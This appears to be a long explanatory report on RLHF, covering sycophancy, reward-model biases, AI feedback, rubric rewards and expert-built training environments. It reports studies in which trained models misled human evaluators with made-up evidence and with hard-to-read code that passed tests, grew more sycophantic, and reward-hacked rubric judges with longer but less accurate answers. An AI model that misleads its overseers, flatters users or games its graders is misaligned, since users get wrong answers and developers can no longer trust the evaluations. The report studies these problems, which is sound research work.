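RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. On the reading task, the trained model supported its wrong answers with more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, it wrote programs that were hard to follow and passed the few tests people thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often.

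In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in this study's code. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never received the passage. Training under these conditions could teach a model to sound right without teaching it to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

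Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement.

The critics didn't repeat the human study. People accepted more wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' trained models, but on the reading task neither the model nor its reward could check most of the facts. The experiment is therefore a good warning about rewards that can't distinguish true from false, but much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the GPT-4o episode suggests the same of training on users' ratings.

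### How a small tilt grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic. They divide the possible answers to prompts in which the user has a false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give one kind of answer a higher average score than the other. If the Bradley–Terry model fits annotators' choices, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer.

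This average can be negative even if annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, where agreeing would be absurd. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting answers a slightly higher average score.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which favours high-scoring answers by the same formula that DPO is derived from. If a share q of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the share after training is:

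new share = q × E(agree) / [q × E(agree) + (1 − q) × E(correct)]

E(agree) is the average of exp(score/β) over the starting model's answers that agree with a false belief, and E(correct) is the same average over its answers that correct the belief. Sycophancy increases if E(agree) is larger than E(correct). If 20% of answers agree at first, each agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than each correcting one, and β is 0.1, the share that agree rises to 65%. With the same scores and β, a starting share of 1% rises to 7%, and a starting share of zero stays at zero.

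When the penalty is strong, the average scores determine whether agreeing answers become more or less common, but when it is weaker, a few very high scores can matter more. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1 and the tenth scores 0.4. The agreeing answers have a lower average, and when β, the strength of the penalty, is 1, their share falls from 20% to 19%. When β is 0.1, their share rises to 59%, even though a developer who compared only the average scores would expect it to fall.

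Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

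This could explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. However, during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. The same reward can therefore have different effects depending on the prompts and how the developer optimises for it. The mathematical argument also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no real developer has.

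### Is the fault in the data, the reward model or the optimiser?

Researchers can't tell from a biased assistant alone which stage of training caused the bias, because each stage builds on the last. Some experiments separate the stages' effects by changing one stage and holding the others fixed.

| Possible source | Test that isolates it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgements | Change an answer's style and compare people's verdicts with the facts | Annotators missed more errors in assertive answers |
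| Reward model | Compare its choices with people's on the same pairs | Reward models favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did |
| Optimiser | Keep the reward fixed and select from more answers | Agreement rose only where the reward already favoured it |

In their test with a correctness reward, Wen and colleagues kept the optimiser and changed the reward. The result suggests that most of the harm from optimisation came from exploiting faults in the reward.

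The source of a bias affects what a developer should do about it. Better annotators won't stop a reward model from scoring jargon as if it were expertise. Flattery is different because Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people preferred it, though not always on the same pairs. A reward model that matched those people's preferences perfectly would still reward a lot of flattery.

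### Are newer models still affected?

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models date from 2024, but Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models still often favoured agreement in 2026. The evidence about confident tone is older and comes from models that Hosking and colleagues tested in 2023. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

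*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of where sycophancy comes from. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some of which began with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Pretrained models already gave some weight to such claims, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's.

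By contrast, supervised fine-tuning introduced the tendency to give in to an objection. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. Later preference training reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, another open model.

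So preference training isn't always the main cause of sycophancy, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* found too. Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models much surer of their answers. A newer model that changes its answer less often may therefore be just as influenced by the user, but more confident in its answer to begin with.

Leading models were still sycophantic in 2025, but it is hard to say how much they have improved. Yao and colleagues didn't test the models of late 2026, and results from different years may measure different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and object that none of this work checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

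### Reducing shared biases

Instructions such as NVIDIA's rule about length can help when annotators don't realise what they are rewarding. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings followed specific errors more closely when the raters had checked the answers for those errors. A checklist therefore changes what annotators notice, but may also draw their attention away from faults that aren't on it.

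Annotators find it hard to judge accuracy and style separately. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators marked more factual errors in them, although being irrelevant made them no less true. The bias towards assertive answers also appeared when annotators judged factual errors separately. A developer could rewrite each answer in a neutral tone before sending it to a fact-checker, though none of these studies tested this.

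Fact-checking tools help only if people have time to use them. Wen and colleagues gave readers the passage and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. But the readers had only three minutes, and a typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read. A developer that wants accurate labels will probably have to pay for fewer, slower judgements.

Shapira and colleagues expect less sycophancy if someone other than the prompt's writer judges the answers. They haven't tested this, and crowdworkers in a study by Sharma and colleagues sometimes preferred sycophantic answers even when the misconception was someone else's.

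Developers can also correct the reward model. In the worked example, subtracting 0.2 from every long answer's score would remove the bias. Real data is harder to correct because some of the preference for length is justified. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training pairs in which the version with more jargon, flattery or another such feature always lost. The models' choices then conflicted with people's majority judgement on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10. The reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench. The correction therefore seems worthwhile, although most of the conflicts remained.

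Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. A program can count words and bullet points, but to penalise sycophancy it has to recognise both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement:

penalty = β × log[E(agree) / E(correct)]

The penalty applies only when this number is positive. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 65%, the penalty would be 0.2, which cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 20%. It wouldn't remove the sycophancy already present after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several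 answers.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. Before Claude 2's reward model scored an answer, they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. The answers it chose were then consistently less sycophantic, but a judge that always ranked truthful answers above false ones would have done much better. For the hardest misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. Without the added request, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. For about half of these misconceptions, then, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one.

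## How much of the human's part can AI feedback, rubrics and automatic checks take over?

As of 2026, a human comparison costs a developer about one dollar, and sometimes more than ten, according to Lambert. A comparison by a leading language model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on judgements that don't each require a person. A model can compare answers (AI feedback) or score them against a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a program can check them without a human or model judge.

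### One prompt, three substitutes

Suppose a parent asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill between friends in whole cents, with an explanation for a 12-year-old. Answer A's function works. It splits 1,000 cents between three friends as 334, 333 and 333, but its explanation uses the word "modulo" without defining it. Answer B explains the idea with slices of pizza, but its function returns 333 three times and loses a cent.

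For AI feedback, the developer can follow the procedure that Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used at Google:

1. Write instructions for the judge, such as "correctness first, then clarity for the intended reader", and add the request and both answers.
2. Have the model write out its reasoning about the two answers.
3. Read off the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as its verdict. Suppose A gets 80% when it comes first.
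4. Swap the answers and repeat. Suppose A now gets only 50%.
5. Average the two results and train a reward model on the 65%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62 in the Bradley–Terry model.

Lee and colleagues also tried having the model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This removes the need for a reward model, which can go out of date.

A rubric is a list of criteria that someone who knows the subject writes for a single prompt. A model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights below for essential criteria, important ones, pitfalls to avoid and optional extras.

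| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares always add up to the bill | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains who pays a leftover cent | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Avoids unexplained programming terms | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Uses an everyday example | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.59** | **0.41** |

An automatic check runs both functions on a few hundred bills and adds up the shares. A passes and B fails. The check can't assess the explanation, though a program can test some features of writing. Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with "g". A developer can ask a model for the poem with and without that condition and use the two results as a ready-made comparison.

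People still write the judge's principles, the rubric's criteria and weights, or the tests, and in all three cases they decide what the assistant should be good at. Developers can also combine the methods, in this example by testing the function and grading the explanation with a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

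### Do AI labels match human ones?

Lee and colleagues trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of the time. People then judged the outputs of both sets.

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model before this training | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the model before this training | 64% | 63% |
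| Replies judged harmless (64% before this training) | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

When people compared the two models' summaries, each model won half the time. Combining both kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone. These results were impressive for 2023, but the human labels did not set a very high standard. The dialogue labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

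The price difference has remained large for simpler work too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a person's label for a TikTok comment that might be hate speech cost 8.3 cents, while a label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent.

Developers can also have people label only the pairs that an AI is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, a language model labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones that don't fit the rest. The program reverses the labels that conflict most strongly, people judge the next most doubtful pairs, and the cycle repeats. The labels became about as accurate as if people had labelled every pair, with 6–7% of the human work. If a human label costs $5 and an AI label one cent, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $36,000 instead of $500,000.

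This kind of routing misses a mistake that the model makes throughout the data, because the reward model learns the mistake too and the affected items don't look doubtful. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), another survey, describes methods that route items by the model's confidence or by a separate verifier's assessment. These methods would also miss a mistake that the model makes confidently and the verifier shares.

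For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million for training. People checked a small part of the data over eight rounds. Language models labelled more pairs after seeing similar ones that people had judged. The reward model's mistakes determined which kinds of pairs to label next. Models then filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

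In an early test, adding pairs that only language models had filtered raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. A second experiment changed what the people had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 1.1 points |
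| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 3.2 points |

The three batches of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point difference could be chance. People who only read the answers may therefore have added little more than the models did. The large gain came from people who could look up facts and have an AI assistant run code, but made the final decision themselves. Stronger AI judges might now do better than the ones in this test.

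On narrower judgements, models already agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Gunjal and colleagues describe HealthBench as an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with detailed criteria written by physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared how an open model and physicians judged whether answers met such criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with physicians was 0.698, and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.672.

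But the physicians' verdicts were an uncertain standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) accounted for who was judging and which criterion applied, and about 82% of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained. The model was also only applying criteria, which is easier than working out what a good answer should contain.

### Where AI judges go wrong

Like people, AI judges may favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues found this especially in smaller models, and averaged the results from both orders to counter it. Averaging doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in either order. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that scores for HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, now include a correction for length.

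The wording of the question also affects AI judges' verdicts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on research ideas with scientists' ratings. The AI verdicts changed considerably when the judges were asked whether one idea was "worse" than the other instead of "better".

An AI judge applying a rubric can give an answer credit it hasn't earned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 53,000 cases in which the judge used in training marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in the rest it accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required.

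Two capable AI judges can also reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared a model's answers from before and after rubric training, without seeing the rubrics. On science questions, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer 1% of the time, and GPT preferred it 90% of the time. A developer using only one of them would have found the training a clear success or a clear failure depending on which judge it chose, and more labels from either wouldn't show which was right.

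### Who should write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What produced the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

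Model-written rubrics worked about as well as physician-written ones when the model had a good answer to work from. In that case, the expert contributes the answer instead of the rubric. But GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the final test, so some of the gains may reflect what that particular model accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with their panel on 17% of medical criteria.

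In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method of generating rubrics recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, even though it started from some human-chosen criteria. One request in the benchmark was impossible to fulfil completely. The human rubric required the answer to say so, whereas the model's rubric checked for details such as particular software libraries. The model's rubric therefore favoured an answer falsely presented as complete over an honest one that worked within its limits.

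Human examples and corrections can help models write better rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote more human-like rubrics after seeing human ones for similar questions. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model did better on HealthBench when physicians had revised the automatically drafted rubrics used to train it, but rubrics that a model wrote using general health principles worked about as well. Physicians may therefore not need to revise every rubric.

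### Higher scores for worse answers

In the bill example, suppose answer B adds a sentence saying that the first friend pays any leftover cent. The function still loses the cent, but B now meets a second content criterion. Its reward rises to 0.66, above A's 0.59, so training would favour the answer with the broken function.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents this problem in medicine. Training a small model on rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer got the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, one of which was that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in text.

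To fix this, the researchers group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the first two criteria in the bill rubric form one group and the last two another, B's score falls back to 0.41. In the medical test, grouping criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit raised the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8. The second is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though that model's cautious answers left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

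A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using a fairly reliable judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular things in the answer, and less than 9% was for making true claims or avoiding things the answer shouldn't contain.

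*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics detect dangerous mistakes by planting one error in each of many medical answers. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors judged that about 80% could change a diagnosis or treatment. HealthBench's criteria scored the original answer above the altered one only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The criteria detected foreseeable errors, such as telling someone who needs urgent care to wait, more often than wrong doses.

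Checking each claim against web searches caught about 78% of the planted errors in a set where the rubric had given the original answer and the altered one the same score. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong, which would take an expert.

Some researchers repair the rubrics or change how training uses them. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI judge to examine HealthBench Professional, and the judge flagged 30% of the criteria for combining several requirements. Splitting these criteria changed scores by up to 16 points on the affected conversations, but did not change the ranking of the six models tested. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn a template that satisfies the whole list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects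 in a rubric before training starts. None of these methods can ensure that a rubric includes every important criterion.

### Hard tasks and simulated workplaces

Data vendors now sell the material these methods need. According to the article 科技迷M carried, AI companies had worried that training on people's ratings made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable enough for real work. Programming was an exception, because a model could run its code and learn from the result. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in fields without such a test.

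Surge AI's tax benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026), for example, contains 50 simulated assignments with 1,789 files, including contracts, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. Tax experts wrote the assignments and the grading criteria, and each assignment went through three layers of expert review. In a training environment of this kind, an AI agent reads the files, does the work and receives a reward for the criteria it meets.

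In one assignment, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. On either date, she could exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax because she would have lived there for at least two of the previous five years. But she could lose that benefit if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time. Writing a good criterion for this assignment requires an expert who knows that the deadline matters, even though Anna didn't ask about it.

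The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of the time. A pass means meeting at least 95% of the criteria, so an answer that misses two out of 20 fails but may still be useful. Surge sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still need it.

Some environments combine automatic checks with rubrics. PhysicianBench, one of the tests used in *InclusionMed*, gives agents 100 cases in a simulated medical records system. A program checks whether the agent changed the records correctly, and a judge uses a rubric to grade the agent's reasoning and notes.

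茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. Mercor, which sells the work of experts, replies that they remain irreplaceable in high-stakes fields such as law. People still make the environments, sometimes with help from chatbots. An article carried by 科技迷M describes a retail expert who had to write requests that models would fail. When the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to write them for her.

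### Which developers still use human comparisons?

NVIDIA and Skywork both describe collecting human judgements in 2025. NVIDIA trained reward models on its comparisons, while Skywork used human-checked pairs to test its reward models and guide its AI labelling.

Less is known about the companies with the strongest models. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training doesn't give the number of paid comparisons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, but they could be buying comparisons, rubrics or simulated offices. In accounts published in October 2026, some Mercor workers were still rating chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, but they didn't know which client the work was for. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

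Smaller teams often skip human comparisons altogether. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human data eventually.

### Marginal or indispensable?

The case that human comparisons are becoming marginal rests partly on price, since AI judges keep getting better and cheaper while an hour of a person's time costs about the same as before. Tests are also better than human opinion for much of programming and maths, because a working test catches wrong answers that can convince a reader. For other tasks, an expert can write a rubric once and a model can apply it to every answer produced in training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt at each step, too many for any team of annotators to keep up with. On this view, people's time is better spent on criteria and difficult tasks than on comparing pairs of answers.

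Someone who considers human comparisons indispensable could accept all of this and still ask how the developer knows that its AI judge is right. When two judges disagree as completely as DeepSeek and GPT did about the science answers, the developer needs evidence from outside both to settle it. An experiment or a reliable source could settle a question of fact, but only people's reactions can settle a question of taste, such as whether a child finds the pizza explanation clearer. And if annotators are supposed to decide on behalf of the public, as in Coyne's authority role, a model's prediction of their decision doesn't have the same legitimacy, even if it is accurate.

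Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias". "Low" is relative, because people share some biases, as the evidence on length and confident tone shows. But some mistakes differ from person to person and can cancel out, while a single AI judge may repeat the same mistake on every pair.

A developer that uses people mainly to check an AI judge needs far fewer human comparisons. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of 400 pairs, the true rate is probably within four percentage points of that. Checking 20 subjects separately, with 400 pairs each, would take 8,000 pairs and cost $120,000 if three people judged each pair at $5 a judgement. Those 8,000 pairs are a small fraction of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, but the developer would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the judge or the assistant's answers changed noticeably.
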